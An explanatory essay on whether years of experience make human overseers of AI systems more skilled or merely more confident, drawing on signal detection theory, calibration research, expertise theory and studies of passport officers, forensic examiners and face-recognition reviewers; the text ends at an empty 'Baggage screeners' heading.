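# Does experience make human overseers of AI better, or only more confident?

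## What overseers of AI do, and how their skill and confidence are measured

A human overseer of AI checks a system's outputs or actions and can accept, correct or stop them. Hospitals, passport offices and software companies rely on overseers, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Employers often choose overseers for their years in a profession. That experience may make them better at catching an AI system's mistakes, or only surer of their own judgement. Finding out which requires measuring skill and confidence separately.

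In the framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself produce better outcomes.

### Three overseers at work

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist checking whether a patient is bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool analyses the head scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist reads the same scan, decides whether the tool is right and, if it is not, overrides it and changes the report. Treatment is delayed if both the radiologist and the tool miss a bleed, while a false report of one can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

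Passport officers work with face-recognition software. According to HM Passport Office's *Confirming identity checks* (2026), the software used in Britain compares an applicant's new photograph with the one on their passport record and with photographs on a watchlist, and staff must deal with the results. In Canada, an officer reviews the application by hand if the photographs don't match, according to the government's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*. Software can also search a whole database. The Australian system reproduced for a test in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) returns the eight faces on file most similar to the applicant's. The officer then checks whether any of them is the applicant under another name, which would suggest fraud.

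The third overseer is a programmer supervising a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, edits a program's files, runs tests and returns the finished change. The programmer reads the changed lines, tries the program, then approves the change, asks for another attempt or stops the agent partway. Errors are harder to identify here than in the passport office, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. A change to a program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that nobody notices for a year.

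All three people judge individual outputs as they arrive, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. Other staff may oversee the same system less directly, such as a developer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy across thousands of cases.

### What "experience" can mean

Experience could mean any of four things for an overseer of AI. Tenure is the number of years a person has spent in a job or profession. Volume is how many cases the person judges in a given period. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the AI works on, such as radiology or programming. System experience is time spent working with a particular AI system, or with AI in general.

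Long service in a profession does not always mean much practice at overseeing AI. A radiologist with 25 years in the profession may have started using the hospital's new tool last week, while a programmer two years out of university may have reviewed an agent's work every day since graduating. Within one office, longer-serving staff can even do less of the relevant work. Among the passport staff whom White and colleagues tested, the officers who checked the software's lists as one task among many had served 8.2 years on average, while the specialist examiners, who spent far more of the day comparing faces, had served 4.3.

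Domain experts also don't necessarily know how AI fails. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically assign oversight either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. For example, a radiologist can recognise a bleed, but years of reading scans without AI could not have taught them that the tool performs badly on scans from a certain machine. Someone trained only to monitor the tool may know this but may not be able to recognise a bleed.

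### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a new overseer checks them all. The overseer catches 12 of the wrong answers and rejects 8 correct ones.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 answers) | 72 correct acceptances | 8 false alarms |
| AI wrong (20 answers) | 8 misses | 12 catches |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Overall, the newcomer judged 84 of the 100 outputs correctly, accepting 72 correct ones and catching 12 wrong ones.

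That total is less impressive than it looks, because someone who approved everything without reading it would have been right 80 times. If the AI had made only 2 mistakes in 100, that person would have scored 98%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an overseer, and it becomes a worse one as the AI improves.

The catch rate also has a weakness, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same complaint about laboratory studies of people watching for rare events. When the detection rate falls, the watchers may have become worse at seeing the events or only more reluctant to report them.

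Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics from the study of perception, separates these two explanations. Each output gives the overseer some evidence that something is wrong, such as a faint shadow on a scan or a difference in the shape of an ear. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the overseer has to set a threshold and reject whatever lies above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average from right ones. The position of the threshold is a mere leaning, towards "reject" if it is low and towards "accept" if it is high. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a way to study how well people detect an AI system's inaccurate and unfair outputs. In terms of the two rates, the standard formulas are

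$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the leaning, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With this way of scoring, a positive c means a leaning towards accepting. For the newcomer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which makes d′ about 1.53 and c about 0.51.

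A more suspicious colleague checks the same 100 answers, catches 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 20 of the 80 good answers. The colleague's d′ is 1.52, practically the same, but c is lower, at −0.08. The colleague has a much higher catch rate (80% against 60%) but clearly lower overall accuracy (76 right against 84). The two can detect errors about equally well but have different thresholds for rejecting an answer. Which threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A hospital, for example, may gladly accept some needless second looks to avoid missing a bleed.

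A large face-matching test shows the same problem with real people. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people twelve pairs of photographs each. Nine pairs showed different people whom commercial software would have declared a match, and three showed the same person twice. The reviewers caught between 79% and 91% of the false matches, depending on how strictly the researchers had set the software. They also rejected, or were unsure about, a third of the true matches. Part of the high catch rate therefore came from a tendency to answer "different people", which the test may have encouraged because three quarters of the pairs did show different people.

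The reviewers' sensitivity also depended on the software. It fell from 1.81 at the most permissive setting to 1.24 at the strictest, where the only false matches left are between strangers who look very much alike. The share of false matches that reviewers let through varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of comparable accuracy. A catch rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the errors the system makes, so a fair comparison of newcomers and veterans has to give them the same errors.

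Measuring skill also requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and in daily work often nobody knows. Researchers therefore use planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted into the work to see whether the checker finds them, or proficiency tests, which score the checker on cases whose correct answers the examiner knows. Even then, the test must contain enough cases to produce some false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that if people start with almost no false alarms, a loss of sensitivity and a growing reluctance to report look the same in the data.

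### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists this over-reliance among the main objections to human oversight, because it leaves wrong and unfair outputs undetected.

Overseers can also miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. A radiologist who would have missed a bleed even without the tool lacked the skill or information to find it. A radiologist shows automation bias if they would find the bleed unaided but pass the scan after the tool has marked it clear. To isolate the bias, researchers have to compare judgements made with and without the machine's suggestion. Edakoth and colleagues hid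 the software's verdicts from their reviewers for this reason, so their figures show what people can detect without the machine's influence. Reviewers who know that the software has declared a match may well catch fewer errors.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, reports that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI, and that overseers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. It uses the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%, to raise the question of how often those doctors could tell the tool's good diagnoses from its bad ones. The averages alone don't answer this, because doctors who are less accurate overall could still be useful overseers if they are good at the cases the tool gets wrong. Only their catch and false alarm rates on the tool's output would show whether they are.

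### Confidence, and the veteran

In this example, a veteran with twenty years in the profession checks the same 100 answers. The veteran also catches 12 of the 20 errors and rejects 8 good answers. Both overseers are right 84 times in 100, with the same catch rate, false alarm rate and d′. When asked how sure they are of their judgements, the newcomer says 80% on average and the veteran says 95%.

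Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their judgements that are right. People are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than their average accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. The veteran and the newcomer are both right 84% of the time, but the veteran's average confidence is 95%, which is 11 percentage points too high, and the newcomer's is 80%, which is 4 points too low. If this pair is typical, experience makes overseers more confident but not more accurate.

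Average confidence doesn't show whether a person is surer when right than when wrong, which matters a good deal in practice. The newcomer might state 85% on each of the 84 correct judgements and 54% on each of the 16 mistaken ones, an average of 80%. Another, equally accurate person might state 80% on every case. Judged by average confidence, their calibration is the same, but only the newcomer's ratings help a supervisor decide which judgements to recheck. The simplest measure of this difference, one of several in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong, which is 31 points for the newcomer and zero for the other person.

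Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity and warn against confusing it with a person's general level of confidence. A shy person, for example, may give every judgement a low confidence rating. Sensitivity scores also tend to rise when the task is easy, so comparing people of unequal skill is risky. Fleming and Lau favour a measure called meta-d′, the d′ at which an observer with ideal insight would produce the confidence ratings that the person gave. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's real d′ gives a ratio that is ideally 1. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the judgement was lost when the person rated their confidence.

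In a human-machine team, this ability can make up for lower accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, took image labels from 145 people and several AI classifiers, and used a statistical rule to choose the answer more likely to be right, given the confidence attached to it. In some pairings the less accurate partner produced the more accurate team, because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A human overseer may not weigh confidence as consistently as the rule did. Li and Steyvers add that poor calibration can often be corrected afterwards. An employer who knew that the veteran's 95% confidence should be read as 84% could adjust for it.

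Suppose a hospital sends a case to a second reader whenever the first is less than 90% sure. If the newcomer always states a figure below 90% and the veteran always states one above it, all of the newcomer's judgements get a second look and none of the veteran's do, so no second reader can catch the 8 errors that the veteran missed. Colleagues who disagree with the veteran may also defer because the veteran sounds more certain.

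Rule-makers and employers commonly use years of experience as a stand-in for skill, because a CV lists years of work but hardly ever the share of errors a person caught. This works only if skill rises with experience, and it does not always. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that Australian passport officers' accuracy was unrelated to their length of experience.

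## When practice should improve judgement, in theory

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether experience improves judgement, as most people would expect it to for someone who has checked passports for ten years. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, psychologists now largely agree that expert judgement exists but develops only under particular conditions. Those conditions are often missing when people check an AI system's work.

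### Regular cues and a chance to learn them

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the best-known account of these conditions. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, both psychologists, had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. The paper starts from Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to explain how. Recognition becomes a skill only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what is happening, and the person has an adequate chance to learn them. Learning them takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

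Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, although at first they can't say how. Sick infants do show early signs, and the nurses see enough infants to learn them. By contrast, twenty years of trading shares offers little to learn, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at static subjects such as physics. As Kahneman and Klein report, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and test pilots, but poor performance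 among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts in the successful professions tended to have plenty of experience and good feedback, and to work with predictable outcomes and material that did not change while they examined it.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. This matters for oversight because finding a bleed on a scan and noticing that an AI tool has gone wrong may be separate skills that depend on different cues.

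Klein points out that genuine experts can tell when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern, while Kahneman worries about professionals who carry their confidence from tasks they do well to tasks they do badly. Which happens to an overseer probably depends on what the AI's mistakes look like. A garbled report will seem odd to an experienced overseer, but a false report that is fluent and well organised may not.

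### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

Both men hold that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, and they cannot tell from the feeling whether an intuition reflects skill or luck. It is safer to ask whether the environment has valid cues and whether the person has had the chance to learn them.

Kahneman and Klein describe their sharpest remaining differences as emotional. They have different hunches about how often intuition fails, and Klein still strongly dislikes talk of "bias". In a piece about Klein on the website Edge, Kahneman called him "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition". Kahneman usually sees the difficulties of introducing formal methods as obstacles to overcome, while Klein sees them as reasons to doubt the methods.

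The two traditions also measure expertise differently, which affects how one would judge an overseer. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and take the best practitioners as the standard. Those in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare a professional with a statistical model that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than a novice and still be less accurate than the model. Similarly, a veteran overseer might catch more errors than a newcomer but fewer than a simple automatic check.

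Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgement, in case conditions change, but that operators tend to become passive once the algorithm is in charge. They also conclude that algorithms beat people most clearly when the cues are too weak for people to find and use consistently, or so reliable that people fail only through lapses of attention. Neither situation is promising for a human supervisor. But they were writing in 2009, mostly about simple statistical formulas, and AI now does well at many tasks between these extremes, where human skill can develop.

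### Why years at work are not the same as practice

A person can work among valid cues for decades without learning much more about them. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, distinguish ordinary work from deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. The learner has to try, understand the task, repeat it or something similar, and get immediate, informative feedback. Without adequate feedback, they say, even highly motivated people improve very little.

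Work rarely offers these conditions. Mistakes at work can have serious consequences, so people stick to methods they trust. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of those test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred pitches.

*The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance* (Ericsson, 2006) reports that most professionals reach an acceptable level of performance, begin to work more or less automatically and stay at that level for the rest of their careers. After the first two years, length of experience is only weakly related to job performance. Highly experienced programmers, for instance, do not always outperform computer science students on programming tasks.

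People on such a plateau can often still improve. In an early study that Ericsson and colleagues recount, typesetters with around ten years' experience improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when a bonus scheme rewarded better performance. Some veterans may therefore perform below their ability because nobody has given them a reason to try harder, which is a different problem from a lack of feedback.

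*Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews researchers' dispute over how much of expert performance deliberate practice explains. For oversight, the weaker claim that people learn little from repeating a task if they don't find out how they did is enough. Overseers also see few of the errors they are supposed to find. If 4% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, someone has to check 1,000 of them to see 40 errors. A practice set in which half the outputs were wrong would supply 40 errors in 80 cases, and the trainer could give the right answer after each. Pilots already rehearse rare events this way. Ericsson cites a study in which expert pilots handled real emergencies more successfully if they had practised the same emergency in a simulator.

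### How confidence grows without skill

A lack of feedback would explain why people stop improving, but not why they become confident. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) tries to explain why people trust their own judgement so much when research finds it so fallible. The explanation is largely about the outcomes that people never see.

An employer sees how the people it hired turn out but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If 80% of all applicants would do the job well, an employer who chose at random would be happy with 80% of its choices. The apparent success rate also depends on how selective the employer is and on any help it gives new staff. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined these influences with how well the judgement actually predicted performance. In their later review *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), they report that people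 could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

The review gives the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and he takes this as proof that he was right. To test his belief, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well. That might lose him money, so even a waiter who understands the problem may choose not to do it.

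Hogarth later used the term "wicked" for environments in which people are likely to learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell one of his examples, about an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients and so gave them the disease.

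An overseer can produce a harmless version of the same effect. Suppose a programmer rejects an agent's change and asks for another, and the new one works. The programmer may well conclude that the rejection was right, although the original might have worked too.

Feedback may not reduce confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each of them. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained as sure of his judgements about individual candidates as before. An overseer who receives only an annual accuracy figure might react the same way.

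### A thousand outputs

A numerical example illustrates the feedback problem. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the errors, wrongly rejects 20 good outputs and accepts the remaining 960, of which 20 are wrong. If only one in ten missed errors is later discovered, perhaps because a customer complains, the reviewer hears of 2 failures among the 960 accepted outputs and infers that 99.8% of them were right, when the true figure is 97.9%.

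The table compares this reviewer with one who rejects 40 outputs at random and one who accepts every output without reading it. The figures are averages, rounded to whole outputs.

| Reviewer | Outputs accepted | Errors among them | Failures that surface | Accuracy the reviewer infers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors | 960 | 20 | 2 | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Rejects 40 at random | 960 | 38 | 4 | 99.6% | 96.0% |
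| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 99.6% | 96.0% |

A reviewer who catches half the errors lets through half as many as one who reads nothing, but the resulting difference in the complaints they hear is two per 1,000 outputs, which chance can easily hide. If each missed error independently has a one-in-ten chance of surfacing, then in about a quarter of batches of 1,000, the reviewer who reads nothing will hear of no more failures than the other.

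Rejections can mislead reviewers even more. Often someone redoes a rejected output without anyone checking whether the original was wrong. The reviewer who catches half the errors may therefore count all 40 rejections as catches, compare them with the 2 known misses, and estimate a catch rate of 95% when the real rate is 50%. By the same reasoning, the reviewer who rejects at random would estimate 91% when the real rate is 4%. A programmer who confirms every bug before rejecting a change avoids part of this mistake, but 20 confirmed catches and 2 known misses still suggest a catch rate of 91%.

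The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the real share must vary widely. A coding error that crashes a program surfaces within minutes, but a passport officer may never hear about an impostor who got through. If half of all missed errors surfaced, the first reviewer would hear of 10 failures and the one who accepts everything would hear of 20, which is much harder to overlook.

Reviewers could also run their own version of the waiter's experiment by having someone recheck a random sample of what they accepted. A sample of 100 from the first reviewer's 960 would contain about two errors. Rechecking takes time, and it works only if the second person can find errors the reviewer missed.

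Rare errors are a further problem because people who learn from repeated experience tend to give rare events too little weight (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022, *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*). Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that people rely on a small sample of their past experiences. In the example above, two in every 100 accepted outputs are wrong on average, yet a reviewer who went by the last 100 would recall no failure about four times in five.

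A better AI system makes this worse. If a new version produces 10 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 40, the reviewer who accepts everything will hear of only one failure and infer an accuracy of 99.9%. A reviewer's confidence could rise year after year because the AI is improving, even if the reviewer learns nothing.

### When the system changes

An overseer who has learnt to catch one system's errors may not be able to catch the next one's. Hogarth and colleagues (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they apply it. They call a learning environment kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't. A new model can make a kind environment wicked, because its errors may differ from the ones the overseer learnt to catch.

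Suppose a programmer learns over a year that an agent's faulty changes tend to be untidy, with leftover fragments and inconsistent names. The company then switches to a model that writes tidy code whether or not the code is correct. The programmer's cue no longer works, and if they have come to trust tidy code, they may miss errors that a newcomer would have looked for. The test by Edakoth and colleagues showed that a change of face-recognition software can likewise make false matches easier or harder to spot.

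Domain experts who trained without AI, such as the radiologist, face the mismatch from the start. But their knowledge of the subject stays useful when the software changes, so how much of their skill carries over should depend on how far the tool's errors contradict what they already know.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If these accounts are right, studies of overseers and similar professionals should find the following:

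- Where people seldom learn about their misses, tenure should have little relation to accuracy after the first year or two. Confidence should hold steady or rise.
- One-sided feedback should mainly change people's threshold for rejecting an output. Overseers who hear complaints only about needless rejections, for example, should become more willing to accept, with a lower catch rate, a lower false alarm rate and about the same sensitivity (d′).
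- Domain expertise should help most with errors that contradict knowledge of the subject, and least with plausible errors that only someone familiar with the AI system would expect.
- System experience should lose some of its value when the model changes, and those who relied most on the old model's telltale signs should lose most.

The same theories also predict that practice should produce real skill where the cues are regular and people find out promptly whether each judgement was right. Sensitivity should rise with the number of judgements that receive feedback, and confidence should come to match accuracy, as it reportedly does among weather forecasters. A few weeks of practice on planted errors, with immediate feedback, might then improve an overseer's judgement more than several additional years in the job.

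The theories would be in doubt if prompt, accurate feedback on many cases left motivated people no better at detecting errors. They would also be in doubt if long-serving overseers who almost never learn of their misses were still clearly more sensitive than newcomers, though researchers would first have to rule out the simpler explanation that the worst checkers had left the job.

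## Tests of working screeners and examiners

Passport offices are a good place to test the theory, because staff there compare faces every day but rarely learn what they missed. Researchers have given officers cases with known answers and compared each officer's score with their years of service.

### Passport officers and live impostors

White and colleagues ran their 2014 tests at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working hours. In one test, students posing as applicants brought numbered cards to 30 officers at their desks. When an officer typed in the number, a laptop displayed a photograph for ten seconds, either of that student or of another who looked similar. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour could not give the answer away.

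The officers caught 86% of the false identities and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Real impostors are probably harder to catch. The photographs in the test were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from a pool of 17 students of the same sex. A real fraudster can search more widely for a passport whose owner resembles them.

Some of the officers had recently joined and others had served for more than twenty years, but length of service made no detectable difference to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.24, on a scale from −1 (accuracy always falls with service) to 1 (accuracy always rises with service). A correlation this weak could easily arise by chance among so few people.

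Two years later the researchers showed pairs of photographs to 27 officers and 38 university students. The officers took much longer over each pair, but they did better than the students in only one of four conditions, when they had to recognise the same person in a new photograph and an official identity photograph. On a standard face-matching test, officers averaged 79%, compared with a published average of 81% for the general population. On both tests, accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

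Nearly all of these officers had completed a short training module on comparing faces feature by feature. White and colleagues attribute the officers' failure to improve to a lack of feedback. They add that officers may not realise how hard the task is, because people recognise familiar faces so easily. The feedback explanation fits the theory, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't compare officers with and without feedback.

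### Eight faces chosen by software

White and colleagues (2015) tested passport staff on a task much closer to overseeing AI: checking lists of eight faces that the face-recognition software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Staff had 18 seconds per list to decide whether any of the faces was the applicant's and, if so, which one. Each person checked 180 lists. Half the lists included a photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years earlier, and the other half contained only lookalikes.

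The 24 general passport officers, known as review staff, gave the right answer on 48.1% of the lists. The 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Passport officers who use the software check about 60 lists a day on average, so the review staff had far more practice than the untrained group, but this practice had given them no measurable advantage. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, scored 69.1%.

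Someone who answered "none of these" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, without finding any duplicate applications. In a benchmark test on police photographs, the software had placed the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. Because the review staff misjudged about half the lists, White and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of software and staff together is roughly half what the benchmark suggests.

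The review staff had between two months and 26 years of service. The correlation between length of service and accuracy was −0.25 for the review staff and exactly zero for the examiners. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Each person checked 180 lists, so luck could account for only a few points of that difference. An employer choosing someone to check these lists would therefore learn much more from a forty-minute test than from their CV.

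These results can't rule out a small benefit from experience. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.25 among 24 people is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.2, and we can learn almost nothing from a sample of seven examiners. The study also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through their careers. If good reviewers tend to move on to specialist jobs, the people who stay longest will be the weaker ones, which could hide real improvement. If poor reviewers tend to leave instead, experience could appear to help more than it does.

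In a larger test, with 204 participants, passport officers matched unfamiliar faces more accurately than novices. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), who cite this test in *When experience does not promote expertise*, conclude that most of the evidence still points to no benefit from professional experience for people who do routine, high-volume face checks.

### Why the specialists did better

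The study cannot show that training caused the examiners' lead of 21 percentage points. It included only seven examiners, and they differed from the review staff in several ways. They had received more training, spent more of the day comparing faces, and worked alongside other specialists, who could discuss difficult cases with them and may have given them feedback. The passport office had no formal selection test for examiners, but people who believed they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it.

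The examiners were also much less likely to pick the wrong face. When the applicant was on the list, however, they wrongly answered "none of these" about as often as everyone else, although a group of seven is too small to rule out an advantage. In a fraud check, this second error is more dangerous because it lets the fraudulent application through, while picking the wrong face may start an investigation of an innocent person.

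People with no professional training can do as well as the examiners. Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven of them averaged 76% on the same test of eight-face lists, against 69% for the examiners and 46% for students. The difference between the super-recognisers and the examiners could be due to chance. Talent could therefore have produced a score like the examiners', though this doesn't prove that it did.

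A larger comparison came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several universities. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave five groups of people the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be very difficult. Participants rated each pair from +3 (strong evidence of the same person) to −3 (strong evidence of different people). The table gives each group's median accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen non-matching one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

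| Group | People tested | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster and less rigorous comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The students did the test in one sitting while everyone else had three months, so the fingerprint examiners are a fairer comparison for the face specialists. The examiners were used to careful forensic work but had no special training in faces. They did worse than all three groups of specialists, so time and diligence can't fully explain the specialists' lead. Face training, practice and natural talent all remain possible explanations, and Phillips and colleagues suspect that both talent and training contribute.

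Unlike the Australian review staff, the reviewers in this test clearly outperformed untrained people. They may have had better training, and they certainly had more time, because they were not limited to 18 seconds. They could also use their own laboratory's tools. Even so, being a specialist did not guarantee a high score. About half of the facial examiners scored higher than 95% of students would be expected to, but every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student. Each person judged only 20 pairs, so some of this variation must be luck.

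The researchers also ran four algorithms on the same pairs. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96, better than 73% of the face specialists. In two years, face recognition software went from the level of an untrained person to that of a good forensic examiner, and it has improved greatly since. The error rates that White and colleagues measured in 2015 therefore don't apply to a passport office using current software.

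Better software does not necessarily make the human's job easier. White and colleagues found that people were more easily fooled by lookalikes that software had picked from a huge database than by those that researchers had picked by hand in earlier studies. A better algorithm should find even closer lookalikes. Skilled people could still contribute in 2017, though. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiner was not overseeing the algorithm, because a formula combined their independent judgements and the examiner never had to decide whether to overrule the algorithm.

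### Fingerprints and handwriting

Forensic scientists have run some of the largest tests of professionals on cases with known answers. These are called black-box studies because they record only the evidence examiners are given and the conclusions they reach. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, such a study treats education, experience, technology and procedure as a single entity. It can measure how often examiners are right, but it can't by itself explain why.

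In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The non-matching pairs were hard ones, drawn from an automated search of the prints of more than 58 million people. Examiners wrongly declared a match in only 0.1% of non-matching comparisons, but excluded the right person in 7.5% of matching comparisons.

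About 85% of the examiners wrongly excluded someone at least once during the test, yet 65% said they weren't aware of ever wrongly excluding anyone since finishing their training. Many laboratories don't routinely recheck exclusions, so examiners have little chance to discover these errors. Examiners who knew of past mistakes were no more or less likely to wrongly exclude someone in the test than those who didn't, so awareness alone did not seem to help.

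To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe a later test of 156 examiners, who compared prints with candidates from an automated search. Each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs without knowing the proportion. The examiners declared false matches in 0.2% of non-matching comparisons, and one person made most of these errors. Errors were also concentrated in a minority of the 173 firearms examiners tested in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. About four in five made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. A profession's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often a particular examiner makes mistakes.

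The best evidence on years of experience in forensic work comes from handwriting comparison. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, gave 86 examiners up to 100 comparisons each over about ten months. Half of the examiners had at least 16 years' experience. For each comparison, the examiners chose one of five answers, from a definite "same writer" through "no conclusion" to a definite "different writer". They gave a definite "same writer" answer in 3.1% of comparisons between different writers, and eight examiners made more than half of those errors.

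The researchers looked for links between performance and 27 facts about the examiners' backgrounds. They found none for experience or for how often people examined handwriting, but they did find one for training. The 63 examiners who had completed at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified in court before finishing it, were more reliable when they gave definite answers. Their definite "same writer" answers were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the other 23.

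It is less clear that training made the examiners better at telling one person's handwriting from another's. The better-trained examiners gave a definite answer only 35% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. They gave fewer wrong definite answers, but also fewer correct ones. Training may therefore have changed the examiners' willingness to give a definite answer more than their ability to tell writers apart. Hicklin and colleagues did not assign people to training at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

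*The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* reports that Australian fingerprint examiners train for five years and that several experiments have found them more accurate than novices at telling whether two prints match. Together with the handwriting results, this suggests that people in these professions may gain much of their skill during training, when a supervisor can correct them, and rather little over the following decades. But no study here followed the same examiners from training to retirement, which would test this directly.

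### Baggage screeners

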